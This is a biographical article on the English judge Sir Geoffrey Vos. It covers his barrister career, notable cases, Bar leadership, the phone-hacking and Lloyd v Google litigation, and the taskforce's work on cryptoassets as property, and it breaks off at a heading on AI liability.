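# Sir Geoffrey Vos: from commercial barrister to Master of the Rolls

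## Education and practice as a barrister, 1973–2009

Sir Geoffrey Vos (born 22 April 1955) is a retired English judge. He practised as a barrister for about three decades, became a High Court judge in 2009 and an appeal judge in 2013, and was Chancellor of the High Court from October 2016 to January 2021. He then served as Master of the Rolls, the second most senior judge in England and Wales, until he retired on 31 October 2026. In his later posts he campaigned for online justice and for clear legal rules on digital assets and artificial intelligence.

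### The Bar and the courts

Most lawyers in England and Wales are either solicitors, who advise clients and run their cases, or barristers, who specialise in arguing cases in court and giving expert opinions. Barristers are collectively known as the Bar. A would-be barrister must join one of the four Inns of Court in London (Inner Temple, Middle Temple, Lincoln's Inn and Gray's Inn), because only an Inn can "call" someone to the Bar. The next stage is pupillage, a year's apprenticeship in which the pupil shadows an experienced barrister for the "first six" months and can take cases in the "second six". Most barristers are self-employed and share premises and clerks in groups called chambers, or sets. A permanent place in chambers is called a tenancy, and many pupils never get one. A minority of barristers later "take silk", or become Queen's Counsel (QC), known as King's Counsel (KC) since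 2022.

The larger civil cases start in the High Court and the smaller ones in the county courts. The High Court's Chancery Division hears most Chancery work, which consists of cases about trusts, wills, companies, insolvency and property. Appeals go from the High Court to the Court of Appeal, and a few go on to the Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in October 2009.

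### From natural sciences to Lincoln's Inn

Much of what is publicly known about Vos's early life comes from him, chiefly from a 2024 interview with Anthony Inglese in *Counsel*, the Bar's magazine. After University College School in London, he won a place to read Natural Sciences at Gonville and Caius College, Cambridge. He was 17, and he left almost at once for Nairobi, where he taught maths, French and science for a year at Starehe Boys' Centre. Many of the boys were older than he was. That year he decided he had done enough science and wrote to the college by air mail to ask if he could study something else. The college posted him a booklet of degree courses. He read a few lines about law, decided to become a barrister and replied the same day, telling his parents afterwards. He began his Law degree in 1973, according to Gonville & Caius College's *Caian Sir Geoffrey Vos appointed Chancellor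 of the High Court* (2016).

Vos had no money when he went to the Bar. His father, a leather merchant, had recently died, and his brother thought the profession too risky. He turned down one good pupillage because the chambers had kept him waiting for hours before the interview. When Inglese suggested the word "bolshie" for this, Vos replied that "arrogant might be a better word". The set where he spent his first six months of pupillage offered him a tenancy and then withdrew it. He spent the second six months at a set with 24 pupils, working in magistrates' courts, mostly in Slough and the Thames Valley. He stayed on there unofficially until those chambers rejected him too, along with the future Baroness Scotland. Finally 3 Stone Buildings, a set in Lincoln's Inn, took him on and let him bring his criminal and county court cases. He built a practice from there, and it had become more commercial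 by the time he took silk in 1993.

Accounts differ on which Inn called Vos to the Bar and how long he headed his chambers. At Vos's swearing-in as Master of the Rolls, Lord Burnett, then Lord Chief Justice, said that Lincoln's Inn had called Vos in 1977 (Judiciary of England and Wales, *Swearing-in Ceremony*, 2021). Vos says he joined Inner Temple as a student and Lincoln's Inn only later, when he started to practise there. Inner Temple therefore probably called him, and his later membership of Lincoln's Inn could explain the mistake. According to the *Counsel* interview, he headed his chambers for 15 years, but Burnett dates this to 1998 to 2009, which is 11 years. Since Vos left practice for the bench in 2009, 15 years would mean that he took over in about 1994, within a year or so of taking silk. That is possible but early, so Burnett's dates seem safer.

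### Cases at the commercial Bar

Vos lists the litigation over Barings and Maxwell among his big cases. Of those with a good public record, Gooda Walker, decided in October 1994, had the most money at stake. At Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, private investors called "Names" then backed policies with everything they owned. They were grouped into syndicates, and an underwriter chose the risks for each one. The Gooda Walker syndicates dealt in excess of loss reinsurance, which pays the part of another insurer's loss above an agreed sum. Five catastrophes followed, including the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and Hurricane Hugo. Vos was lead counsel for 3,095 Names, who claimed £630 million for losses from 1988 to 1990.

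The defendants argued that the Names had knowingly accepted unlimited liability in a risky business, and that nobody could have foreseen such a run of disasters. Mr Justice Phillips disagreed. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1994), he held that a Name who accepts unlimited liability still expects the underwriter to use skill and care to avoid losses. A competent underwriter would have planned how much exposure the syndicate should carry, and would normally have bought reinsurance to stay within the plan. The Gooda Walker underwriters had relied on past experience, which is a poor guide to catastrophes. The judge faulted them for running heavy exposure unintentionally, without a plan or a proper analysis of the risk, though he did not think heavy exposure was negligent in itself.

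The Names won, but they could recover only the losses they would have avoided if reinsurance had covered the exposure. The Independent's *500m pounds victory for Lloyd's names* (1994) reported that the Names put the likely award at £504 million, by far the largest in the English courts. Michael Deeny, who chaired their action group, said the strain of the losses had helped to drive half a dozen Names to suicide.

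Vos's case for the estate of the painter Francis Bacon went worse. Bacon died in 1992, and his estate later sued the Marlborough gallery, his dealer since 1958, for up to £100 million. The estate argued that Marlborough owed Bacon a fiduciary duty (a duty to put his interests before its own), had breached it, and had exerted undue influence over him. Antiques Trade Gazette's *Bacon estate launches £100m civil suit against Marlborough* lists the estate's allegations: commission of up to 70 per cent, a flat fee of $40,000 for 47 series of prints worth £25–30 million, and up to 33 paintings that the gallery had not satisfactorily shown it paid for. Vos told the court that one Marlborough director could be described as Bacon's "keeper or minder", and that the gallery removed his finished pictures "as soon as the paint was dry". Marlborough's barrister called the action "a try-on" and asked the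 judge to throw it out. Mr Justice Patten refused in May 2001 (Bailey, 2001, *Bacon Estate v. Marlborough gallery to go to High Court in January*).

The parties abandoned the case at a formal hearing twelve days before a three-month trial was to begin. The estate had also alleged that Marlborough blackmailed Bacon in 1978 to stop him moving to the Pace Gallery in New York. Pace's director believed he had probably heard this from the art historian Michael Peppiatt, but in February 2002, two days before the hearing, Peppiatt told Marlborough that he knew nothing about any blackmail. In a film shot shortly before his death, Bacon also seemed satisfied with the way the gallery sold his work. Each side paid its own costs, which together may have come to £10 million (Bailey, 2002, *The Estate of Francis Bacon drops legal action against Marlborough*). The estate pointed to the evidence that Marlborough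 had released and to the serious illness of its sole beneficiary, but maintained that the conflict of evidence over blackmail was unresolved. The gallery said the whole case had been unfounded.

Vos also told Inglese about a case in which he had to learn to write in Chinese so that he could explain to a Chinese judge in Hong Kong why a will was not forged. He did not name the case, but it was almost certainly the dispute over the estate of Teddy Wang, a businessman who was kidnapped in 1990 and never seen again. The South China Morning Post's *Even richest woman may feel pinch of court costs* lists Vos among the barristers hired by Wang's widow, Nina. A will from the month before the kidnapping left her everything, and her father-in-law contested it. After a 171-day trial, the judge ruled in 2002 that the will was a fake and that Nina Wang had "probably" written part of it herself, as The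 Independent's *'Little Sweetie' loses battle for slain husband's fortune* reported. If this was the judge Vos had in mind, his explanation did not succeed. Nina Wang lost her first appeal, but in September 2005 Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal unanimously upheld the will, holding that both lower courts had applied the wrong standard of proof. The ruling gave her control of a business empire worth HK$24 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nina Wang olive branch after win*. Some lawyers thought it strange for a final court to make its own findings of fact, according to Hui's *Lawyers question court rulings in Nina Wang case*.

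By the end of 2006 he had a £2 million Chancery practice, according to Catherine Baksi's profile in the *Law Gazette*. That year he had led for Apple Corps, the Beatles' company, against Apple Computer. Under a 1991 agreement, the Mail & Guardian explained, Apple Corps could use the name for the record business and Apple Computer could use it for computers, telecommunications and data processing. Apple Computer later began selling music through iTunes. Mr Justice Mann (2006), in *Apple Corps Ltd. v Apple Computer, Inc*, heard the claim over five days in March and April. In May he found no breach and called the use of the logo "fair and reasonable", as quoted in TechSpot's *Apple Computer beats Apple Corps*. The Law Gazette's *Slice of the apple* noted that the underlying problem was that technology had developed beyond anything the parties could have contemplated in 1991. Vos later spent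 much of his time as a judge on problems of this kind.

### Leading the profession

Vos helped run the Bar's affairs for more than a decade. Successful commercial barristers seldom do this, partly because they give up more income than others to do it. He was secretary of the Chancery Bar Association from 1994, its vice-chairman from 1997 and its chairman from 1999 to 2001. At the Bar Council, which represents barristers as a whole, he chaired the professional standards committee in 2004 and 2005, became vice-chairman in 2006 and was chairman in 2007.

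Regulation took up much of that time. The Bar Council both represented and regulated barristers until 2006, when it handed regulation to a new, separate Bar Standards Board. Vos says he created "the blueprint" for the board. The dates are consistent with his account, since he ran the professional standards committee in the two years before the board began work.

As chairman he then had to deal with the Legal Services Bill, which proposed a Legal Services Board to oversee all the profession's regulators and a single office to handle complaints from all its clients. He broadly supported the bill but wanted changes. He told Andrew Towler, in the Solicitors Journal interview *Geoffrey Vos QC*, that the Lord Chief Justice should have to approve appointments to the new board, and that its powers to intervene should come in stages. He also wanted the complaints office to be able to send complaints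 back to a regulator with a good record, which he thought the Bar's regulator had. Ministers refused to allow this, and the Act Parliament passed in October 2007 set up one ombudsman scheme for complaints about both barristers and solicitors.

Vos had led the Bar's response during 2006 to Lord Carter's review of legal aid, the public money that pays lawyers for people who cannot afford them. He argued for moving money from the top of the profession to barristers doing smaller and shorter cases, who had gone ten years without a rise. "That rebalance was achieved, and it was long overdue," he told Baksi. In *When efficiency adds up to proficiency* (2007), a press interview reposted by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, he said barristers had "no right to claim proper remuneration" from public funds unless they could show work of the highest quality. His proposals included compulsory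 training for advocates four to six years after call, a grading scheme, and a review board to which judges, solicitors and clients could report poor performers. The interview also shows an early interest in court procedure, which later dominated his career. He called it "astonishing" that two barristers and a judge could not settle a simple point by telephone and had to travel to a hearing.

His other theme for the year was access to the profession. Vos, whom Baksi described as having had a middle-class upbringing and an education at a private school and Cambridge, accepted that the Bar drew too heavily on the better-off. Students left university in debt, then paid for the Bar Vocational Course, and still had no guarantee of a pupillage. He and his predecessor, Stephen Hockman, had set up a working party on the problem under Lord Neuberger, a senior judge, and it made 57 recommendations in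 late 2007. By then, two schemes that Vos cared about were running. One offered Year 12 pupils (aged 16 and 17) placements in the profession, and the other offered cheap loans for the vocational course.

In *An accessible legal profession working in the public interest*, the text of a lecture he gave in December 2007, Vos (2008) explained why he thought access to the profession mattered. His argument was less about fairness to the people shut out than about public confidence, on which lawyers depend. He reasoned that the public "will never have confidence in a profession drawn from a monolithic social group", and repeatedly said that the profession "must be representative of the community it serves". The lecture's evidence only partly supports this. Vos cited a survey in which 96 per cent of barristers' clients were satisfied, and he blamed the loss of confidence mainly on the handling of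 some 18,000 complaints a year against solicitors, but neither figure has much to do with who gets into the Bar. The survey also found that only about 27 per cent of people using barristers thought them "trusted and highly regarded", which is better evidence, though it does not show that social background was the reason.

Vos wanted politicians to speak of lawyers as they spoke of doctors, nurses and teachers. In *Turning the tide*, Vos (2007) called on the government to promote the law as a public service, and in the December lecture he described lawyers as "public servants supporting a justice system". He reported one modest success, a letter from the Lord Chancellor, Jack Straw, acknowledging what lawyers contributed internationally. He was still not satisfied with access to the profession in 2024. He told Inglese that the Bar had not been an egalitarian place when he started and was "still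 a bit like that now".

### Part-time judging and the choice of the bench

English courts use practising barristers as deputy judges, and Vos sat as a deputy High Court judge from 1999 until 2009. He joined the Courts of Appeal of Jersey and Guernsey in 2005 and that of the Cayman Islands in 2008. These small jurisdictions have large financial industries and bring in senior lawyers from outside to hear appeals. The Cayman post alone took two weeks in every six months. Vos did this work alongside a practice that his clerk remembered for its long hours. According to Burnett, the clerk once saw three hours' work on Christmas morning recorded on a timesheet from Hong Kong and assumed it was a typing error, but the entry was correct.

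Vos applied successfully to become a full-time High Court judge in 2007, as his year at the Bar Council was ending, but kept putting off the start. He was enjoying his practice and arbitrating in several countries, and from 2008 he chaired the Social Mobility Foundation, a charity that mentored able children from poor families. That work also made him consider going into politics. By his own account, which is the only one, a politician talked him out of it by telling him that he was used to achieving 90 per cent of what he set out to do, and in politics would manage "10% at best". Vos joined the Chancery Division in October 2009.

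## High Court judge, appeal judge and Chancellor of the High Court, 2009–2021

### The phone-hacking claims

A High Court judge usually sits alone, hears the witnesses and decides both the facts and the law. But in very large cases, much of the work comes before the trial. Vos's most prominent task in the Chancery Division was pre-trial work concerning the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid published by News Group Newspapers. The paper's journalists had used a private investigator, Glenn Mulcaire, to listen to other people's voicemail messages.

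Mulcaire and the paper's royal reporter, Clive Goodman, were convicted in November 2006 of hacking the phones of a handful of people, and went to prison. Four years later, many more people suspected the paper had hacked their phones and began to sue. Lawyers for more than a dozen MPs and well-known figures asked for a single judge to manage the claims, according to The Lawyer's *Vos J to oversee claims relating to News of the World*. The then Chancellor, Sir Andrew Morritt, chose Vos in March 2011.

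A managing judge decides what the trial will be about, which cases will go first and what each side must do beforehand. The parties fight hardest over disclosure, when each side must hand over relevant documents, including those that damage its own case. In *Various Claimants v News Group Newspapers Ltd & Anor*, Vos (2012) explained how he had managed the claims. He planned to try five or six lead cases together with the "generic issues", questions common to all the claims, such as how Mulcaire and the paper had worked together. The other claimants could then see what their cases were worth and settle.

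He made his first disclosure order on the generic issues in July 2011. In September the actor Jude Law, one of the claimants, alleged that News Group had concealed what it had done and deleted emails, and in November Vos ordered the company to explain the deletions in a formal statement. In December News Group made sweeping admissions about its arrangement with Mulcaire, the unlawful methods used and the journalists who had received the results. It would not admit that senior staff had known of the wrongdoing and covered it up, but it agreed that the court could assess part of the damages as if they had.

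News Group then argued that these admissions made further documents unnecessary. Vos disagreed, and in January 2012 he ordered a search of three laptops belonging to a senior employee, and of six desktop computers, for evidence of why the emails were missing. He said that if he had accepted the same argument in early 2011, "the entire course of the phone hacking history might be very different".

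All of the first 60 or so cases settled, most for between £15,000 and £100,000. The last, brought by the singer Charlotte Church, settled on the morning the trial was due to start, so no trial brought the facts out in public. On the same day, however, Vos allowed the Guardian to have the claimants' general allegations and News Group's response, with the names of some journalists and executives replaced by numbers.

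Vos later wrote that without the court's earlier orders, much of this "might have been successfully concealed forever". The claim is plausible because the company made its main admissions only after months of disclosure orders, although Vos was judging his own work and News Group was under other pressure too. The police began a new wave of arrests in April 2011, and in July the Prime Minister announced a public inquiry into the press under Lord Justice Leveson.

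By October 2012 there was a second group of 154 claims, and this time Vos refused to order more general searches. The claimants had just dropped their demand for exemplary damages, which punish a defendant. They still wanted aggravated damages, which compensate for the extra distress caused by a defendant's conduct and depend on how each person was affected. News Group estimated that searching one set of documents would cost over £500,000 and another about £1 million. Vos said the decision did not come easily, given the company's record of withholding material, but that "you can have too much of a good thing". He did order the company to hand over nine emails to or from Mulcaire.

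He had hoped that a trial of lead cases in June 2013 would set a scale of damages so that everyone could "move on", but this did not happen under him. 5RB's *Various Claimants v News Group Newspapers Ltd* records that by July 2013 Mr Justice Mann, who had decided the Apple Corps case, was dealing with disclosure. Mann gave guidance on damages for hacking in 2015, but in a case against another publisher, Mirror Group Newspapers. Claims against News Group were still before the High Court in May 2024, when Fancourt (2024) ruled on them in *Various Claimants v News Group Newspapers Limited*.

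### The Court of Appeal and the European network

Vos moved to the Court of Appeal in October 2013. Its judges normally sit in threes and review other judges' decisions, so a judge used to running cases alone has to persuade two colleagues. Vos told Inglese that he "probably went to the Court of Appeal too soon" and that his first couple of years there were his most difficult on the bench. He added that the appeal judges were "less collegiate as a group then".

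During this period he was also president of the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ). Many European countries have a council, independent of government and parliament, that supports the courts. The network has linked these councils across the EU since 2004, according to Irish Legal News' *Mr Justice O'Moore elected president of European Network of Councils*. The Judges' Council of England and Wales was a member when Vos was president.

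Vos was elected president of the ENCJ in June 2014 and began his 18-month term on 1 January 2015, according to the network's own notice, ENCJ (2014). Solicitors Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos appointed Master of the Rolls* (2020) instead dates his presidency from the month of his election. His successor, Nuria Díaz Abad, took over on 3 June 2016, according to ENCJ (2016).

The president chairs the network's meetings and speaks for it, especially to the EU's institutions. The post carries no power over governments, so the president relies mostly on persuasion. According to the ENCJ's list of speeches, Vos addressed the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in January 2015, a Warsaw conference on the limits of judicial independence a year later, and a Council of Europe conference in Sofia in April 2016. Persuasion did not settle the question of judicial independence in Poland, at least.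 Díaz Abad spoke to an extraordinary congress of Polish judges that September, and in 2018 the next president addressed the European Parliament on the rule of law in Poland.

### Chancellor of the High Court

Vos became Chancellor on 24 October 2016. Counsel noted that his appointment was confirmed more than a fortnight after Sir Terence Etherton had left the post to become Master of the Rolls. The Chancellor heads the Chancery Division and sits in the Court of Appeal. From 2017 the Chancellor also ran the Business and Property Courts.

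Before the Business and Property Courts were created, the specialist courts for business disputes were split between two divisions of the High Court. The Commercial Court and the Technology and Construction Court were in the Queen's Bench Division, while company, insolvency, intellectual property and trust cases went to the Chancery Division. The split was historical, and a foreign company could tell very little from the names about where to take a dispute. The Business and Property Courts brought these courts under one plain name, in London and in regional centres such as Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham. The new structure also made it easier to move judges to where they were needed and to hear specialist cases outside London.

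The specialist courts kept their own procedures, and the two divisions remained under the new name. The change could look modest within a case. In the phone-hacking litigation, Vos's 2012 judgment was headed "Chancery Division", and Fancourt's 2024 judgment was headed "Business and Property Courts", with "Business List (ChD)" beneath it.

The new courts still needed judges. In *Judicial diversity and LawTech*, Vos (2019) reminded the Chancery Bar Association that a year earlier he had told its best barristers to "step up to the plate", apparently meaning that they should apply to become judges. Vos, who had himself been slow to join the bench, said the earlier speech had a mixed reception.

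Vos was also editor-in-chief of the White Book, the standard guide to civil procedure, from 2018 until he became Master of the Rolls. The book contains the rules of court with a commentary. At the 2021 swearing-in, Lord Burnett joked that Vos was probably the only one of the hundreds of people watching who had read both volumes from cover to cover (Judiciary of England and Wales).

### Lloyd v Google

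One of those rules was central to Vos's most ambitious judgment as Chancellor. Richard Lloyd, a former executive director of the consumer group Which?, sued Google in 2017 on behalf of iPhone users in England and Wales. Apple's Safari browser blocked third-party cookies, small files that let advertising companies follow someone from one website to another, but it made some exceptions to keep certain web functions working. Google allegedly used these exceptions between August 2011 and February 2012 to put its own advertising cookie on iPhones without the owners' knowledge. It could then see which pages they read and for how long, and offer advertisers groups of users with labels such as "football lovers". Google had already paid $22.5 million and $17 million to settle American cases about the same conduct.

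England has no general class action of the American kind. Lloyd relied on an old procedure that allows one person to represent others who have the "same interest" in a claim. They need not sign up or even know about the case, but their claims must be alike. Lloyd therefore could not seek compensation for individual distress or financial loss, so he asked for the same sum for each user for losing control of their data. His side suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion for more than four million people, according to Lord Leggatt (2021), in *Lloyd v Google LLC*.

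Because Google is an American company, Lloyd needed the court's permission to serve the claim on it. Mr Justice Warby refused permission in October 2018. He held that the users had not suffered "damage", which the Data Protection Act 1998 required for compensation, and that their positions differed too much for one person to represent them all. He also thought the lawyers and the company funding the case would benefit most.

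In the leading judgment on the appeal in *Lloyd v. Google LLC*, Vos (2019) accepted that an ordinary English reading of the Act would require some damage beyond the breach itself. But the Act implemented an EU directive, so he interpreted it according to EU law, which has a separate right to the protection of personal data. He reasoned that control over data had a value, so losing it was a loss. People at airports get free wi-fi by handing over their personal data and pay if they refuse, and Google had been able to sell what it collected.

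He relied on *Gulati v MGN*, the Mirror Group hacking case, to show that the law could compensate this loss. Mann and then the Court of Appeal had held that hacking victims could recover damages for losing control of private information, apart from any distress. *Gulati* was a claim for misuse of private information, not for breach of the Data Protection Act, but Vos thought that both claims protected the same right to privacy and that it would be wrong to treat the loss as damage in only one of them. Claimants would still recover nothing for trivial breaches, and he gave the example of an accidental, one-off leak that was quickly put right.

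This also answered the objection that the users were too different. They had all lost the same thing in the same way, and Lloyd had given up any argument based on individual circumstances. Vos acknowledged that this would reduce damages to the "lowest common denominator". The other two judges agreed, and the claim could go ahead. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2020) called the decision correct in law and welcomed its recognition that control over one's information has value.

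The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision on 10 November 2021, for two reasons given in its press summary, *Lloyd v Google LLC* (2021). First, "damage" in the 1998 Act meant financial or other material loss, or mental distress, caused by the unlawful use of data, not the unlawful use itself. Second, even if loss of control counted as damage, Lloyd would have to prove what Google had done with each person's data.

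The second reason is the more serious problem for Vos's judgment because it does not depend on the meaning of "damage". Some users had been online constantly and others hardly at all, so Google might have taken a great deal from some and almost nothing from others. Vos had treated the claims as alike because they relied on no individual facts. Leggatt concluded that without such facts there was no basis for an award, and he called the attempt to win one "doomed to fail".

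Leggatt did agree with Vos that the "same interest" rule should be applied flexibly. He said that Lloyd could have used the procedure to establish that Google had broken the law, leaving individuals to claim damages afterwards. In practice, few funders would pay for millions of small claims. Panopticon's *Representation of the people* (2021) pointed out that damages for loss of control might still be available for misuse of private information. A later claimant sued on that basis on behalf of 1.6 million patients whose records a London hospital trust had shared with Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind. The Court of Appeal rejected that claim too, as Mills & Reeve's *Court of Appeal pours more cold water on group compensation claims* describes.

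### The first technology speeches

In *Lloyd*, Vos also remarked that the courts might one day have to reconsider a 2014 ruling that an electronic database is not property that anyone can possess. He had been speaking about such questions for some time. His earliest speech on technology as Chancellor was probably a lecture on smart contracts to the Faculty of Advocates, the Scottish Bar, which seems to date from 2017. Smart contracts are written in computer code and run automatically. Someone had told him that they would be everywhere in the financial markets within five years, which proved far too optimistic.

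His main concern in that lecture was trade. With Britain leaving the EU, he wanted English or other UK law to govern international smart contracts so that the disputes and fees would continue to come to Britain. According to Legal Futures' *Vos*, he argued that a British lawyer on an international project also brought in work for British accountants, engineers and architects.

Vos began speaking regularly about technology in the spring of 2018. In March he lectured to the Banking Standards Board on the digital revolution in finance and law, and warned that smart contracts and AI left "considerable scope for fraud" (National Law Review, *Senior English Judge Comments on FinTech*, 2018). In his Law Society lecture on the future of law, which the judiciary published that May, he predicted that technology would transform legal practice within a generation, and said that people used to getting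 everything instantly on their phones "will not make an exception for justice" (Counsel, *Top judge predicts legal revolution*). He also expected lawyers' training to divide, with those helping people with social problems needing more social science and less "hard-edged law" (Legal Futures, *Top judge predicts revolution in use of legal services*).

In 2019 he spoke about technology at least five times. He followed the January speech to the Chancery Bar with *Cryptoassets as property* (Vos, 2019), a lecture in Liverpool on 2 May. Twelve days later, in *LawTech, Smart Contracts and Artificial Intelligence*, Vos (2019) told an audience in Berlin that he had "no technological qualifications" but believed that Europe's judges and lawyers had to make more effort to embrace new technology. In July he spoke at Northumbria University about the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which he chaired and which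 published its statement on cryptoassets that November. Also in November, six weeks after *Lloyd*, he opened *Future Proofing for Commercial Lawyers in an Unpredictable World* (Vos, 2019) with a line from the Economist about data replacing oil as the world's most valuable resource.

By the end of his time as Chancellor, Vos was applying the same ideas to the courts. He told a debate at the Foundation for Science and Technology that business disputes seldom needed everyone in one courtroom, and that many did not need oral evidence. He thought the traditional trial would be largely obsolete once blockchain-based contracts were common (Legal Futures' *Vos heralds end of physical trials in vision of online justice*).

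Vos complained to Inglese in 2024 that people thought his passion was technology, when it was really access to justice. The mistake is easy to understand, since most of his speeches as Chancellor were about commercial clients and keeping their business in Britain.

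## Setting out the law for new technologies: the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce and the European Law Institute

As Chancellor, Vos repeatedly told audiences that businesses needed to know how English law would treat new technologies. Courts are badly placed to tell them, because judges answer the questions that litigants bring, on the facts of one dispute and often years after it began. Vos therefore also worked through expert bodies, which can take up a question before anyone has sued. The most important was the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which he chaired.

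### How the taskforce works

The UKJT began as one of six taskforces of the LawTech Delivery Panel. According to Akin Gump's *Landmark Legal Statement on Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts* (2019), the government, the judiciary and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, set up the Panel to promote technology in the legal sector. The Panel, now the LawtechUK Panel, dates from July 2018, according to the government's news story *New members to bring additional expertise to LawtechUK*. Vos has given both 2018 and 2019 as the year the taskforce began. LawtechUK gives 2020, which cannot be right, because the UKJT published its first legal statement in November 2019.

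The members include two other judges, Lord Justice Snowden and Sir Antony Zacaroli, along with barristers, a City solicitor, a law commissioner and people from the City of London Corporation and the software company DocuSign. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, sends an observer. The Ministry of Justice funds LawtechUK through a grant, though LawtechUK calls the taskforce independent. The UKJT's job is to clarify how English law applies to new technology and to promote its use. These aims are usually compatible, but promoting English law gives the taskforce a reason to conclude that it works.

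In *The Launch of the Legal Statement on the Status of Cryptoassets*, Vos (2019) explained how the taskforce produced its first statement. Members drafted a short list of legal questions, then asked technologists, financial firms, regulators and lawyers whether these were the right ones. Solicitors at Linklaters worked on the consultation paper for free. The taskforce gave the final questions to four barristers, who revised their drafts after comments from 29 consultees. Simmons & Simmons' *What is the legal status of cryptoassets and smart contracts?* (2019) lists the Bank of England and the London Stock Exchange among the consultees. Vos said the answers were "not about what they would like English law to be" but about what the barristers believed it was. He also thought other countries were wrong to start with regulation, because nobody could sensibly regulate an asset without knowing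 what it was in law.

### Can a bitcoin be property?

A cryptoasset such as bitcoin exists as entries on a digital ledger that many computers maintain under common rules. The holder authorises a transfer with a secret code called a private key. Usually no single person runs the ledger or has any right to. The 2019 statement mainly dealt with whether English law would treat cryptoassets as property and whether a smart contract could be legally binding.

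The first question matters because property rights hold against everybody, while a contract gives rights only against the other party. If a company holding your property becomes insolvent, you can generally take the property back before the creditors share out the rest, but if the company only owes you money, you are one of those creditors.

English law has no single definition of property. *Legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts* (Akka, Quest and colleagues, 2019) relied on Lord Wilberforce's test in *National Provincial Bank v Ainsworth*. As Mayer Brown (2019) summarised it, property must be definable, other people must be able to identify it and take it over, and it must have some permanence or stability. Bitcoin passes fairly easily because its ledger shows which coins exist and keeps a lasting record of each transfer.

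The nineteenth-century case *Colonial Bank v Whinney* was harder to deal with because it divided personal property into only two kinds, as Morrison Foerster's *Legal Statement on Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts* explains. "Things in possession" are physical objects, such as a gold bar. "Things in action" are rights that the holder can enforce in court, such as a debt. Bitcoin is not a physical object, and in a fully decentralised system nobody owes the holder anything, so there is no right to enforce. If these are the only two kinds, bitcoin cannot be property, even if it meets Lord Wilberforce's test.

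Akka and colleagues answered that something could be property without being a thing in action. They saw no use in extending that term to an asset that carries no enforceable right, and preferred to treat cryptoassets as a third kind of property. Mills & Reeve compared this third kind to patents, milk quotas and carbon emission allowances. The comparison helps because all three have owners, though none is a physical object or a debt. A sceptic could reply that all three, unlike bitcoin, were created by legislation.

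The legal statement's answer was also more qualified than the headlines about it. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *UK legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts* noted that the answer depended on the asset, the rules of its system and why someone was asking. Under the statement, private keys were not property, and cryptoassets could not be the subject of a bailment, the arrangement by which one person looks after another's goods, because they cannot be physically possessed.

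Smart contracts raised fewer difficulties. The legal statement concluded that code could form or carry out a binding contract if the ordinary requirements were met: the parties must have reached an agreement, intended it to be legally binding, and each given something of benefit. They could be bound even if they did not know each other's names.

### AA v Persons Unknown

A court took up the argument within a month. In October 2019 hackers encrypted a Canadian insurance company's files and demanded bitcoin worth US$950,000 for the software to unlock them. The company's own insurer, a British firm, paid the ransom, according to Hill Dickinson's *Cryptocurrencies recognised as property by the Commercial Court*. The insurer then traced 96 of the bitcoins through the ledger to an account at Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange (Lloyd's Law Reporter Financial Crime, *AA v Persons Unknown and Others*).

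The insurer asked the Commercial Court for a proprietary injunction, which stops people from dealing with particular property while the court decides who owns it. The court could not grant one unless bitcoins were property. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020) records that Mr Justice Bryan heard the application in private because he thought the ransom demands were similar to blackmail. He granted the injunction on 13 December, 25 days after the launch of the legal statement. According to Mondaq's *Into the unknown*, he found the UKJT's analysis compelling and adopted it. He called it "fallacious" to assume that English law recognised only the two old kinds of property.

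English judges had protected cryptoassets before. Simmons & Simmons' *Cryptoassets are property* gives the example of Mr Justice Birss, later Vos's successor as Master of the Rolls, who had frozen a substantial quantity of bitcoin and Ethereum without considering in depth whether they were property. The legal statement therefore gave the courts a reason for something they were already doing. The ruling in *AA*, in which Bryan adopted the barristers' reasoning, was less solid than it sounds. CMS's *English High Court rules in cyber insurance case that cryptoassets are property* pointed out that this was an interim application and that the judge had not heard the respondents' arguments.

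### The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025

The Law Commission recommends law reform to Parliament, and its chair had observed the taskforce's work from the start. The Commission recommended legislation in June 2023. Parallel Parliament's *All 9 contributions to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* shows that a bill reached the House of Lords in September 2024 and received Royal Assent on 2 December 2025.

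In *Property (digital assets)*, Vos (2026) said the Act must be one of the shortest ever. Its one operative provision is that something is not prevented from being property merely because it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. Vos said this removed the uncertainty over whether digital assets were property, which goes a little too far. The Act removes one argument against treating them as property, but it does not declare that bitcoin, or anything else, is property. A court must still consider whether a particular asset has the necessary characteristics.

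Before the Act, another High Court judge could have declined to follow Bryan's decision in *AA*, and a higher court could have overruled it. Neither can now revive the rule that there are only two kinds of property. The Act also covers Northern Ireland, and it is not limited to digital things. The minister told MPs that the bill mentioned them because the problem most often arose with them at the time (Parallel Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Bill [Lords] Debate* (2025)). The first decisions applying the Act had appeared by March 2026, according to 3PB's *Michael Vora Examines Legal Shifts in The Property Act 2025* (2026).

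This took six years. In his Liverpool lecture of May 2019, which he quoted in *The International Jurisdiction Taskforce* (Vos, 2025), Vos had wanted a "quick and simple legislative approach" if cryptoassets turned out not to be property. The legal statement at least gave people something to rely on in the meantime.

### Later statements

In April 2021 the UKJT published its Digital Dispute Resolution Rules, which businesses can write into their contracts. Under these rules, an arbitrator or expert decides disputes quickly and can use a private key to carry out the decision on the blockchain. The parties can stay anonymous. A legal statement of February 2023 covered issuing and transferring shares and debt on a blockchain. Another, in April 2024, covered how insolvency law applies to digital assets, a pressing question after several exchanges had collapsed.

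The government then asked the taskforce to explain what it means in practice to control a digital asset. A panel under Zacaroli published its report on 19 March 2026, according to 3VB's *UKJT Report on Control of Digital Assets published*. LawtechUK says the taskforce publishes at least one legal statement a year, but it published only four between 2019 and 2026, the fourth on artificial intelligence.

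### Liability for harm caused by AI

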